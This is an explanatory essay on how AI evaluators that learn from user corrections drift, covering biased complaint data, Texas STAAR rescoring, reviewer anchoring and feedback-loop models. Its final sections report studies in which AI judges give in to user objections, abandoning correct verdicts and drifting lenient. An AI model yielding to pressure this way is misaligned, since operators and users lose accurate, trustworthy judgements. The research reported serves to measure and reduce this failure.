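There is stronger evidence that individual ratings are unstable. Ratings of the unchanged idea scored 0.59 on a measure of consistency that equals 1 when everyone repeats their earlier score. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 to be confident that their view had changed. Support replies are probably easier to judge than research ideas, but some team leaders who change a 3 to a 4 would still have left it at 3 in another week.

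Fluctuations like these mostly cancel out over many corrections, but averaging doesn't help if all the raters become more lenient together. The Duke researchers gave originality, feasibility and the other criteria about the same weight from one round to the next, so any change in their standards was in the overall level of their scores. If that level did change, an evaluator fitted to one month's ratings would still weigh the criteria correctly a month later, but its scores would be too high or too low overall, and nothing in the rubric would show the error.

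### Rescoring in Texas

Neither study let people choose which work to grade. When people do choose, their complaints become one-sided, as a large-scale dispute over school tests in Texas shows.

In December 2023, Texas began using a computer program to score the essays and short written answers in its school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that the program is trained on answers that people have already scored, and that it scores every English-language answer first. People then score at least a quarter of the answers, including those the program scored with low confidence, and their scores replace the program's. If a school district or a parent disputes a result, a person scores the answer again.

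*STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports 2,758 requests to rescore reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. More than 13,300 scores went up in 2026, about one for every five requests. For 2025, *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (The Dallas Morning News, 2025) gives an interim count of nearly 6,200 raised scores, or 28 percent of requests.

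More requests do not necessarily mean that the scoring got worse. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth to superintendents telling one another that they could and should ask. Rachel White, an education researcher at the University of Texas, takes it as a sign that teachers who read their pupils' essays increasingly disagree with the scores. Both may be right, and we can't tell from the number of requests how much each explanation accounts for.

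The rules make rescore requests one-sided. A district pays $50 for each test if the score doesn't improve and nothing if it does, according to the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*. The state also doesn't let a review lower a score, The Dallas Morning News reports. A district that suspects a score is too high has no reason to request a rescore, because the only possible result is a $50 bill. The rule against lowering scores protects pupils from losing points through an appeal made for them, but it also prevents any rescore from recording that the original score was too high.

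The fee makes districts selective even when scores look too low. Dallas submitted 5,420 tests in 2025 and 35 percent came back with higher scores. At $50 each, the roughly 3,500 others would have cost about $176,000. A large district can treat that as a reasonable investment, but families often can't take the same risk. A Dallas principal thought that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, would be unlikely to risk $50 on a second opinion.

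The stakes also affect which tests districts submit for rescoring. STAAR results count toward schools' A-to-F ratings, and repeated low results can lead the state to replace a district's elected board. A pupil who moves up a performance level may avoid remedial classes or qualify to graduate. Since December 2025, the state has automatically rescored essays when a pupil is within one point of the next level, according to a Texas Education Agency bulletin (2026). One district responded by submitting tests from pupils who were two points away, according to Menchaca's article, which the San Antonio broadcaster KSAT republished.

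KSAT also asked local districts what they had done. Northside used a statistical model to pick out schools and sent 60 tests from one of them, and three pupils reached a higher level. Somerset sent four tests beyond those the state had already rescored, and three scores rose. Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City sent 597, and 144 scores changed. North East looked at its pupils' scores, decided that rescoring wouldn't help them or its schools' ratings, and sent none. These are sensible ways to help pupils and schools, but none produces a fair sample of the program's errors.

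### What a random check found

Texas also sends about a tenth of answers, chosen at random, to human scorers who don't see the program's score. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives the results for eight essay questions, one for each grade from 3 to 10. The two parts of each essay score add up to a total from 0 to 10, and the program's average total ranged from 0.10 points below the human average to 0.21 above it. The program had learned from part of this sample, but on essays kept out of its training the averages differed by no more than 0.24 points.

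So in 2024 the program was neither harsh nor lenient overall, but it often disagreed with human scorers. They gave different scores for ideas, on a scale of 0 to 6, to between 41 and 51 percent of essays. If the human score was higher in about half of those cases, sending random essays to human scorers would raise between a fifth and a quarter of the scores for ideas.

That is close to the share of requests that succeeded statewide. The comparison is rough, because it uses a different year's essays and leaves out the rest of the test, but it shows that thousands of scores can be raised even when the program has no average bias. In July 2025, a Texas court ruled against districts that had sued over the scoring. The chief justice wrote that rescoring shows whether the program and a human agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right.

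The raised scores aren't evidence that the program is harsher than people, either. Of the scores raised in 2026, people had given 42 percent and the program 58 percent. People score only about a quarter of answers, so their scores were raised disproportionately often. This is probably because the state sends people the borderline and unusual answers, on which a second reader is more likely to disagree.

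### If Texas fed the complaints back

Texas officials stress that the program does not learn from one response to the next. A successful request is therefore only an override.

In spring 2024 the state's contractor refitted the program during the scoring period, using human scores from the random sample, and then rescored every answer. The state wanted the program to reflect how pupils were writing that year and how people were scoring their answers. The cases used for this recalibration were drawn at random, not selected because someone had complained.

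Suppose the state had trained the program on the 2026 rescores instead. If every raised score went up by one point, the average correction across all 64,489 requests would be about +0.21. If the software stored only the scores that changed, as a tool that collects corrections might, the average would be at least +1. Either way, the program would learn to give higher scores, even if a random sample showed no average error.

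Pupils whose districts had never complained would also get the higher scores. Less than 0.5 percent of the written answers on reading tests in 2026 had their scores changed, so the standard for more than three million tests would be based on a small and unusual group of cases.

### The arithmetic of selection skew

Suppose an evaluator scores 1,000 support replies: 600 correctly, 200 one point too low and 200 one point too high. The errors cancel, so its average bias is zero, but its mean absolute error is 0.4 points.

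Users contest 100 of the scores that are too low and 10 of those that are too high. Every one of these corrections is honest and accurate. The average correction is

(100 × 1 + 10 × (−1)) / 110 = 90 / 110 ≈ +0.82

An operator who looked only at the corrections would conclude that the evaluator was almost a full point too strict. In general, if L scores are one point too low and users contest a share a of them, while H scores are one point too high and users contest a share b, the average correction is

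(aL − bH) / (aL + bH)

The result depends on both how readily people complain and how the evaluator scores. Here L and H are equal, so the whole +0.82 comes from the difference between a (50 percent) and b (5 percent). Under the Texas rules, b is effectively zero, so the formula gives +1 however lenient the evaluator is.

Raising every score by 0.82 would increase this evaluator's mean absolute error from 0.4 to 0.89. The 200 low scores would be only 0.18 points too low, but the 600 correct scores would become 0.82 too high, and the 200 that were already too high would be 1.82 too high.

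Collecting more corrections doesn't solve the problem. Ten times as many replies, contested at the same rates, would give the same average correction of +0.82 with more apparent certainty. Treating silence as approval doesn't solve it either. If the operator counts the 890 uncontested scores as correct, the average correction falls to +0.09, which is closer to the truth. But the evaluator would then be trained to treat all 890 as right, when 290 were wrong and 190 of those were too generous.

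A random audit avoids the skew. If the operator drew 110 replies at random and had people score them all, the sample would contain about 22 scores that were too low, 22 that were too high and 66 that were correct. The average correction would fall within roughly 0.12 points of zero 19 times out of 20. The audit would use the same number of human judgements as the complaints did.

An operator who knew how often users contest each kind of error (a and b) could correct for the imbalance by weighting the complaints. Each contested score that was too low would count as two errors and each that was too high as twenty, which gives 200 of each and an average error of zero. But to learn that users contest only 5 percent of the scores that are too high, the operator has to check scores that nobody contested, and so needs a random sample anyway.

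### Reviewers who see the evaluator's score first

Some operators ask people to review a set of scores and approve or change each one. This can remove the selection skew if the reviewers don't choose the cases. But it introduces another bias, called anchoring, because people tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 online workers. The main part used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Workers chose from 20 labels, such as mistrust or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4.

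Without help, the majority chose only 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 suggested. When workers could see the suggestions, the figure was between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the screen presented them, and this range includes a group who knew the suggestions came from AI. When the software had already highlighted the suggested labels, all five people agreed on 38 percent of them, compared with 8 percent among the unaided workers.

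The workers didn't seem careless. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group and spent no less time on each excerpt, although some of that time may have gone to answering an extra question about the suggestions. They also felt more confident in their answers. An operator who looked at their speed, attention and confidence would have seen no sign of a problem.

The effect also changed the model's measured accuracy. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and rewards a model both for finding the right labels and for avoiding wrong ones. GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 when judged against those of the unaided workers, and the same labels scored 0.79 when judged against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. The research findings would have changed too. The unaided group applied the label for people who based their vaccine decision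 on data to 4 excerpts, while one of the assisted groups applied it to 19.

The participants were online workers applying ambiguous labels, whereas a team leader would be scoring replies from their own department. Experts may be better at resisting suggestions, and Schroeder and colleagues propose testing this. Newer models would probably also make better suggestions, so accepting them would less often be a mistake. But the gap between 40 and 81 percent is large, and experts would have to be far less susceptible before an operator could ignore the effect.

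It matters most when a company tracks its acceptance rate, the share of scores that reviewers leave unchanged. Suppose the rate for support replies rises from 60 to 80 percent in six months. The company may conclude that the evaluator has learned from its corrections. Let q be the share of scores that the reviewer would also have given independently, and d the share of the remaining scores that the reviewer lets through anyway. Then the acceptance rate is

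A = q + (1 − q) × d

If the evaluator improves and q rises to 0.8, and the reviewer catches every disagreement, A is 80 percent. If q is still 0.6 but the reviewer now lets half of the disagreements through, A is also 80 percent. The company can't tell from A whether it has a better evaluator or a less attentive reviewer. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, q was about 0.4 and the quality of GPT-4's labels never changed, so rates of 81 to 87 percent imply that d was roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

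To find q, the company needs some scores from people who haven't seen the evaluator's scores, as Texas gets from its random sample. Otherwise, an evaluator that learns from approved scores may be learning partly from its own earlier output.

### What users notice that evaluators miss

Despite these faults, user feedback contains information that an evaluator can't get from its rubric. One EvalGen participant who graded outputs before choosing any criteria found rules that the model's instructions didn't contain. Others added criteria when they saw a kind of failure they hadn't thought of. An evaluator that applied only the written criteria would have passed those outputs.

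Shankar and colleagues also measured the effect of having people choose the criteria. They compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier program that picks criteria without human input, on 100 AI-written product descriptions, 49 of them bad. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, and its four checks caught 73 percent of the bad descriptions, while SPADE's nine caught 49 percent. Both programs wrongly failed 39 percent of the good descriptions. In a second test, on information extracted from doctor-patient conversations, both caught the same share of bad outputs, EvalGen with three checks and SPADE with five. Human input kept out criteria that nobody cared about, but it caught more bad outputs only in the first test.

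Complaints can also show where errors are concentrated. Dallas submitted roughly 450 third-grade tests in 2025, and 85 percent of them received higher scores. In nearly 40 percent of cases, the score rose by at least 4 points out of 10. Statewide, scores rose on about 70 percent of the third-grade tests that districts submitted, compared with 28 percent for all grades.

Neither ordinary disagreement between scorers nor the fee, which applied to every grade, explains these figures. The random sample from the year before doesn't explain them either, because the program's average for third-grade essays was only 0.09 points below the human average. Something probably went wrong with the scoring of that essay. The complaints can't show how many other third-graders were affected, but they are a good reason for the state to rescore a random sample of third-grade essays, including some from districts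 that never complained.

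## How the standard moves as corrections accumulate

An operator that lets corrections change its evaluator will usually update it many times. Between updates, users see the new scores, which can change what they think is normal. If a support team's ordinary replies have been getting 4s for months, a 3 looks harsh, even if 3 was the usual score when the company introduced the evaluator. So the team may ask for higher scores in its next corrections than it did in its last ones.

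### A model of the feedback loop

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how far this can push the standard. It follows the score for one fixed kind of work, say an ordinary support reply that the operator thinks deserves a 3.

Call this intended score m, and call the evaluator's baseline, the score it currently gives such a reply, b. Users' sense of normal lies somewhere between the two, and the number a measures how far it follows the scores they see. At a = 0 users hold to the intended standard, and at a = 1 they accept whatever the evaluator has been giving. Their corrections also overstate what they want by a constant amount s, the selection skew, because people contest low scores more readily than high ones. (In the earlier arithmetic on complaints, a and b stood for contest rates, which play no part here.) On average, then, the corrections ask for

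u = (1 − a)m + ab + s

Each update moves the baseline by a fraction r of the gap between u and b:

new b = b + r(u − b)

Putting the first equation into the second gives

new b = b + r[s − (1 − a)(b − m)]

The skew s pushes the baseline up by the same amount at every update. The term (1 − a)(b − m) pulls it back towards m, and this pull grows as the baseline moves away. The baseline comes to rest where the push and the pull are equal:

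b − m = s / (1 − a)

The table shows the error, b − m, for an evaluator that starts at the intended standard, with s = 0.1 and r = 0.5.

| a | After 1 update | After 10 updates | After 30 updates | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.50 | None |

When a = 1, nothing pulls the baseline back, so it rises by r times s at every update, without limit. On a real scale, it would rise until every ordinary reply got a 5.

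The first update has the same effect in every row, so an operator who tests only one update learns nothing about where the process will end. The resting point doesn't depend on the fraction r, so smaller updates delay the error but don't reduce it.

Once the baseline stops moving, the scores users ask for in their corrections are, on average, exactly the scores the evaluator already gives. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of models that influence the data they later learn from, describes this situation. It calls a model "performatively stable" if the data collected while it is in use give no reason to change it, and compares such a point to an echo chamber. A better model may exist, but it can't be found from those data. At a = 0.9, the support company would see complaints that scores were too high cancel out complaints that they were too low, while its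 evaluator scored a full point too high.

Even a random audit would miss most of this error if the same users did the scoring. Random sampling would remove the selection skew, but the users' sense of normal would have risen to 0.9 points above the intended standard. They would report that the evaluator was 0.1 points too generous, a tenth of the true error.

### When the loop corrects itself

If s is zero and a is below 1, the baseline returns to the intended standard by itself after a disturbance, such as a model upgrade that makes the evaluator more generous. With r = 0.5, the error halves within three updates if a = 0.5, but takes 14 if a = 0.9. The speed of recovery therefore depends heavily on a, which nobody seems to have measured for people who correct evaluators.

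An experiment on a different task suggests that it can be well above zero. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sad, and participants at first called 49.9 percent of all the sets sad. They then worked with an AI that called about 65 percent sad, giving their own answer on each set before seeing the AI's. By the last block of trials, they called 61.4 percent sad, so their independent judgement had moved about three quarters of the way to the AI's. People who saw other people's answers instead didn't become more biased.

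The standard of a team leader with a written rubric and years of experience would probably move less than that of someone judging faces that appear for half a second. But the experiment lasted only 300 trials, and a team leader may see an evaluator's scores every day for years.

Something close to the a = 1 case has happened in a rating system without AI. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied an online labour market where employers rate freelancers. The share of five-star ratings rose from 33 to 85 percent in six years. To find out whether the work had improved, they trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to later reviews. The text had become more positive, but by much less than the ratings had risen. They attribute more than half of the increase to employers lowering their standards.

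Their explanation resembles the model. Employers always had a reason to rate generously, because they didn't want to harm freelancers or face their anger. As five stars became common, four stars began to look bad, so a four-star rating did more harm and employers avoided it too. The platform also collected private ratings for ten months, and these fell while the public ones rose. When the platform began publishing averages of the private ratings, the private ratings immediately started to rise.

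The result also depends on the assumption that s stays constant. If users contest some scores that are too high, the skew shrinks as the evaluator becomes more generous, because fewer scores are too low. In the earlier example, where users contested half of the low scores and 5 percent of the high ones, complaints in the two directions would balance once there were ten scores that were too high for every one that was too low. The rise would stop there, but far from the intended standard. Under rules like those in Texas, this balance could not occur because no complaint can lower a score.

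The model also assumes that users respond smoothly to small changes, and a pass mark can break that assumption. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there may be no resting point when people act on whether a prediction crosses a threshold. Suppose ordinary replies score 3.9 and fail, so team leaders complain and ask for 4.2. Once those replies pass, managers notice that nearly everything passes and ask for 3.8. No baseline satisfies both requests, so the scores keep moving back and forth across the pass mark.

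Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a more general form of the same equation. The outcome depends partly on something the model can't influence, such as the quality of a video, and partly on the model's own predictions. When predictions feed back one for one, as at a = 1, plain retraining has no resting point. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions makes retraining settle even if the feedback is stronger than that. Retraining then recovers the ranking of the items, but their absolute scores remain distorted. That may be enough for a video service, but an evaluator's baseline is an absolute level. The penalty also would not remove a constant selection skew, because the skew is just as stable as the quality of the work.

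An evaluator therefore needs a pull towards known human scores. Suppose a share w of the evidence for each update comes from people who score random cases by the intended standard, and the rest comes from users' corrections. The resting error becomes

b − m = (1 − w)s / (1 − (1 − w)a)

With w = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the error at a = 0.9 falls from 1.0 to 0.29. At a = 1, where the baseline previously rose without limit, the error settles at 0.4. This works only if the scorers' own sense of normal hasn't shifted along with the evaluator's, which may rule out staff who see its scores all day.

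In principle an operator could estimate a from the evaluator itself. Hardt shows that three successive versions of a model are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback, because each change is a fixed multiple of the one before. In the example above, the baseline would go from 3 to 3.05 and then to 3.0975 if a is 0.9, or to 3.0875 if a is 0.5. But the last two values differ by only a hundredth of a point, far less than most operators could measure. The method also fails if the company's policy or its users change between updates.

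### Corrections that conflict, expire or spread too far

The model reduces all corrections to one average request. Real corrections contradict each other, and the result depends on how the software combines them. Suppose 53 of 100 corrections to similar replies ask for a 4 and 47 ask for a 3. An evaluator that learned the average would give such replies about 3.5. One that learned the most common answer would give them all a 4, even though nearly half the corrections asked for a 3.

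The AI in the face experiment acquired its bias in much the same way. Glickman and Sharot trained an image classifier on the answers of people who had called 53 percent of the sets sad, and it then called 65 percent sad. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same three-point tilt toward sad, its bias stayed at three points. With random labels that had the same tilt, it called every set sad. When labels carry little information about individual cases, a classifier makes the fewest errors by always choosing the more common label. Inconsistent corrections can therefore move an evaluator further than its users asked. This can't happen in the model, where each update closes only a fraction of the gap.

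Written rules can also interact. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that evaluators gave different verdicts when they applied all the rules at once than when they applied each one separately. A new rule could therefore change scores on matters it doesn't mention.

The evaluator in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) learns general rules from corrections, as MemAlign does, but stores a new rule only if it passes a check for conflicts with existing ones. If rules that fail are discarded, the earliest commenter's view prevails, whereas the latest commenter's view prevails in the memory system described earlier that favours the newest feedback. Two companies with these different systems could therefore collect identical corrections and end up with opposite standards.

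Order can matter even when the corrections agree. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied AI agents that write down lessons from past tasks and keep revising them. They took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes and had the model write notes from the correct solutions. When it wrote the notes from all 19 solutions together, it still solved every puzzle. When it revised the notes after each puzzle, it solved only 10 of the 19 by the tenth round.

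Further tests showed that rewriting old notes caused much of the damage. Agents that rewrote their notes solved 43 percent of a larger set of puzzles. Those that could add or delete notes but not edit them solved 64 percent, and those that kept the original worked solutions instead of notes solved 77 percent. Solving puzzles is different from scoring replies, so these figures don't predict how an evaluator would perform. But they are consistent with the MemAlign result described earlier, where rules worked better alongside the original cases.

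Zhang and colleagues also found that lessons tended to lose the conditions under which they applied. In a household robot simulation, advice for moving an object interfered with a task in which the object had to be washed first. *RLVF* (2024) had already described this problem for written feedback in general. It tested 100 pieces of feedback, each meant for particular situations, and found that existing methods also applied them elsewhere. Explicitly penalising this during training reduced it substantially, but the model then followed the feedback slightly less well where it did apply. The team leader's comment on reply A could also be applied where it wasn't meant to be.

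Corrections can also become outdated when the company's policy changes. Suppose the company stops sending replacements for broken goods and offers only refunds. The stored correction raised reply A to a 4 for offering a replacement, which agents are no longer allowed to do. If nobody marks the correction as out of date, the evaluator would have to infer that from the new policy.

Language models often fail at this kind of inference. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg, then asks for help planning the week's commute. The best model they tested answered 55.2 percent of the questions correctly. A few months later, *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) raised a score on the same test from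 68.6 to 73.6 percent by checking draft answers against the user's changed situation, which still left about a quarter of the questions wrong.

Adding the new policy to the evaluator's memory may not be enough. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), AI agents were given the current value in 55 test episodes but acted on it in only 30. An operator who changes a policy should therefore also find and remove the corrections that depended on the old policy.

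### Over-specialising to past corrections

Corrections that cover only a narrow range of cases can also leave an evaluator poorly prepared to score other kinds. *PromptOps* tested this by recalibrating evaluators repeatedly and then changing the cases they had to score.

The researchers drew streams of 500 chatbot replies from 600 human-rated conversations, in German and English, between online shoppers and chatbots. The evaluator, either GPT-5.4 nano or Gemma 4, scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the software then supplied the average of the human ratings.

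Updates came after replies 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. Each update learned from the ratings that had arrived since the previous one and used the batch before that to choose among candidate instructions. The researchers tried 23 set-ups, which rewrote the instructions, rewrote only the rubric, selected worked examples or combined these methods. They kept six for each model. For comparison, they ran an evaluator that kept its original instructions throughout.

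After reply 214, the stream abruptly switched to a different mix of good and bad replies. The next scheduled update was about 50 replies away, so until then the evaluator used instructions tuned to the old mix. The table gives the mean absolute error of four set-ups on one of the three kinds of stream, with the comparison to the untouched evaluator in brackets. Each figure is the median of three streams.

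| Set-up | Before the change | Just after it | After the next update | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, rewritten rubric | 0.34 (59% better) | 1.04 (11% worse) | 0.84 (16% better) | 0.59 (39% better) |
| GPT, rewritten rubric | 0.37 (58% better) | 0.66 (12% worse) | 0.69 (11% better) | 0.52 (25% better) |
| Gemma, SIMBA | 0.35 (59% better) | 0.58 (31% better) | 0.52 (46% better) | 0.47 (51% better) |
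| Gemma, selected examples | 0.56 (40% better) | 0.53 (40% better) | 0.57 (34% better) | 0.54 (32% better) |

The Gemma evaluator with the rewritten rubric had the lowest error before the change and the highest just after it. The one with selected examples was less accurate at first, but its error hardly changed. An operator who chose a method before the change by its accuracy on recent cases would therefore have picked the one that did worst just afterward.

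On another kind of stream, the first update after the change made some evaluators worse. The error of the GPT evaluator with a rewritten rubric rose from 0.36 to 1.10 after the change and then to 1.33 after the update, more than twice that of the untouched evaluator. The update schedule may explain this, although *PromptOps* doesn't test it. About half of the ratings available for that update came from before the change, as did all the ratings used to choose among the candidate instructions, so the software was still selecting instructions by how well they scored the old cases. After the next update, which drew on newer ratings, the error fell to 0.44.

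By the end of the streams, all 12 set-ups again beat the untouched evaluator, though most by a smaller margin than before the change. The researchers think the rewritten rubrics had become too specialised to earlier feedback, but say their experiments don't prove this caused the failures.

They also tried updating the evaluator whenever its average error over the most recent ratings reached a set limit. With a window of 20 ratings and a limit of 0.4 points, the overall error of the GPT evaluator with a rewritten rubric was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. With GEPA, it was 0.49 instead of 0.59. This method required more updates than the schedule, and with the rewritten rubric, a longer window and higher limit did slightly worse than the schedule.

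The trigger depends on having ratings for all replies. If the support company's software stored only contested scores, each would be at least one point off on a five-point scale, because users don't contest scores they agree with. The average error would always exceed 0.4, and the software would recalibrate after every 20 complaints, however good the evaluator was.

*PromptOps* acknowledges that it treated the human ratings as error-free and supplied them immediately, whereas real feedback is sparse, late and disputed. In the feedback model, both s and a were zero. Every reply had a rating, so there was no selection skew, and people rated the replies before the evaluators scored anything, so the evaluators couldn't influence them. The feedback model also predicts recovery under these conditions. The experiment shows that evaluators can over-specialise and recover, but it doesn't test what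 happens when users push the standard in one direction.

Some evaluators keep matching human judgement without any updates. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes one that checks the short texts a service shows to explain its recommendations. Each week people labelled a sample of about 300 texts, with extra weight on new titles in the catalogue. Throughout a large online trial, the evaluator stayed within the range of human disagreement on every measure, so the operator never had to recalibrate it. However, the reviewers found recurring faults that the agreement figures did not show, including gaps in the rubric.

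### Three meanings of drift

Suppose the average gap between the scores of the support company's evaluator and those of its team leaders grows from 0.3 to 0.6 points within a year. People might call this drift whether the cases, the evaluator or the team leaders had changed, but the company would need to respond differently to each cause.

The cases may have changed. For example, the company may have started selling groceries, and the evaluator may be poor at judging replies about spoiled food. No standard has moved here, although this is one cause of what *PromptOps* calls "judge drift". The company needs human scores for the new cases, because adjusting all the evaluator's scores would distort those that were still right.

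The evaluator may have changed because it was recalibrated or because the supplier replaced the model. The change can affect only one criterion. *Who Drifted* reports a large gap between two versions of an evaluator in their verbosity scores. A cheaper evaluator's scores carried almost no information about verbosity, so it would have been useless as a check. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, warn of a related risk, "meta-evaluation drift", in which AI evaluators continue to agree with one another while moving away from human judgement. If the evaluator has changed, the company can restore the old version or correct the new one's scores.

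The team leaders' standard may have changed, as it did for some of the people who refined their criteria while grading. The company then has to decide whether the evaluator should follow. If the team leaders now expect a delivery date because customers kept asking for one, the old standard is out of date, but if they have just become used to generous scores, following them would make the problem worse.

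In the feedback loop, the evaluator's standard and the team leaders' standard rise together, so the gap between them may not grow. At a = 0.9 and s = 0.1, the two end up 0.1 points apart after the evaluator has moved by a full point. To notice the change, the company needs human scores from before the change began, such as those in an anchor set. It also needs to know which policies have changed since then, because a score that was right under the old refund rules may be wrong under the new ones.

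## Why an evaluator gives in when a user argues with it

In the examples so far, a correction changed the evaluator's scores only after the software stored it. If the evaluator runs in a chat window, a user can also argue with it and get a new score immediately. Suppose reply B correctly received a 3, but a team leader types "This should be a 4" without giving a reason. The evaluator answers that this is a fair point and raises the score.

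*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, points out that most evaluators probably score each case once and never receive an objection. It suggests that moderation appeals could change this. A person whose post the evaluator has blocked, or an AI acting for that person, could argue against the decision and ask for another one.

### How training can reward agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. It probably comes in part from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People choose the answer they prefer from each of many pairs. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices and uses that model's predictions as the chatbot's reward. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, agreement gets a higher reward.

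An evaluator is usually a chat model with grading instructions, so it can have the same tendency to agree with users as other chat models. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises the best-known evidence, which comes from Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic preference data. Human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training towards such preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how training can enlarge this bias and proposes a change that prevents the increase. Ordinary users can notice the problem, as they did in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o.

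### The same argument as a rebuttal and as a comparison

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested whether models respond to an argument or to the fact that a user is making it. The study used eight models: DeepSeek V3, four small and large GPT models from OpenAI, and three Llama models from Meta. It used 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five collections covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects.

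Each model first answered a question and gave its reasoning. The researchers then paired its answer with a conflicting one from another model, so that the original answer was right in about half of the pairs and the other model's answer was right in the rest. In the rebuttal condition, the model received the other model's reasoning as a user message and had to choose a final answer. In the side-by-side condition, the model saw the question and both answers in a new prompt and had to choose the more accurate one.

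The models switched to the other answer in 56.1 percent of cases when the user presented it and in 43.6 percent when they saw the two answers side by side. Llama 3.3 70B had the widest gap, at 86.0 percent against 56.5 percent. DeepSeek V3's gap was small enough to be due to chance, but GPT-4o mini switched more often in the side-by-side comparison.

Switching was right in about half of the pairs. A perfect model would keep all of its correct answers and give up all of its wrong ones. The table averages the results over the eight models.

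| How the other answer was presented | Switched overall | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Rebuttal with full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Rebuttal with half the reasoning | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Formal rebuttal, answer only | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
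| Casual remark on where the arguments differ | 48.6% | 38.1% | 58.8% |
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

Adding reasoning made a formal rebuttal more persuasive even when the reasoning was wrong. The models gave up 16.4 percent of their correct answers when the rebuttal only stated a different answer, and 45.2 percent when it included a full argument, which by design led to a wrong answer. Argument quality still mattered. Another model graded 319 pairs of original arguments and rebuttals on a 25-point scale. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.89 points higher than the original when the tested model switched and 2.58 points lower when it didn't.

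Casual wording had the largest effect. "The answer should be C" contains no more information than the formal answer-only rebuttal, but it raised the switching rate from 24.1 to 84.5 percent. For DeepSeek V3, the rate went from 8.1 to 83.4 percent. Tone may not be the whole explanation, because in the formal version the user asked the model to assess the answer alongside its own earlier analysis, whereas the casual version reads almost like an instruction.

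These models are now old, and each question had one right answer. Whether a support reply deserves a 3 or a 4 is often less clear.

### Yielding under repeated pressure

*Jagged Judges* tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on judgements such as whether a text was toxic or whether AI had written it. The models then faced up to ten rounds of objections. Scripted objections changed between 25 and 71 percent of verdicts, depending on the model, and an AI persuader that adapted its arguments changed 62 to 91 percent. Repeating the question or making trivial changes to the prompt changed only 2 to 9 percent, so random variation explains little of the effect of the objections.

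How often GPT-5 gave in also depended on the task. Averaged over all kinds of pressure, it kept 3 percent of its 1-to-5 scores on whether AI had written a text, but 65 percent of one set of safety judgements.

Yes-or-no verdicts tended to change at the first objection or not at all, while scores on a 1-to-5 scale changed gradually, more often becoming lenient than strict. When the user claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed, 22.0 percent of the scores had moved after one round and 39.6 percent after ten. The study generally counted only moves of two points or more, so the team leader's change from 3 to 4 would not have counted.

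Where the right answer was known, 56 to 63 percent of the changes that scripted objections caused made the verdict worse, compared with 70 percent for the AI persuader. But the objections opposed every verdict, right or wrong. Real users presumably object more often to wrong verdicts, so their objections should do less harm. The researchers also chose difficult cases. On an ordinary sample from one task, the share of verdicts that changed under scripted objections was 5 to 13 percentage points lower.

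*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) found that whether a model gives in depends more on the type of question than on the model. The study tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash, with extended reasoning switched off. After three pushes from the user, the models had adopted a wrong answer in 1.3 percent of conversations about simple facts and 29.7 percent of those about logic puzzles that took many steps to check. They endorsed the user's view in 77.0 percent of conversations about personal choices, which had no right answer. Of these changes, 84 percent came at the first push.

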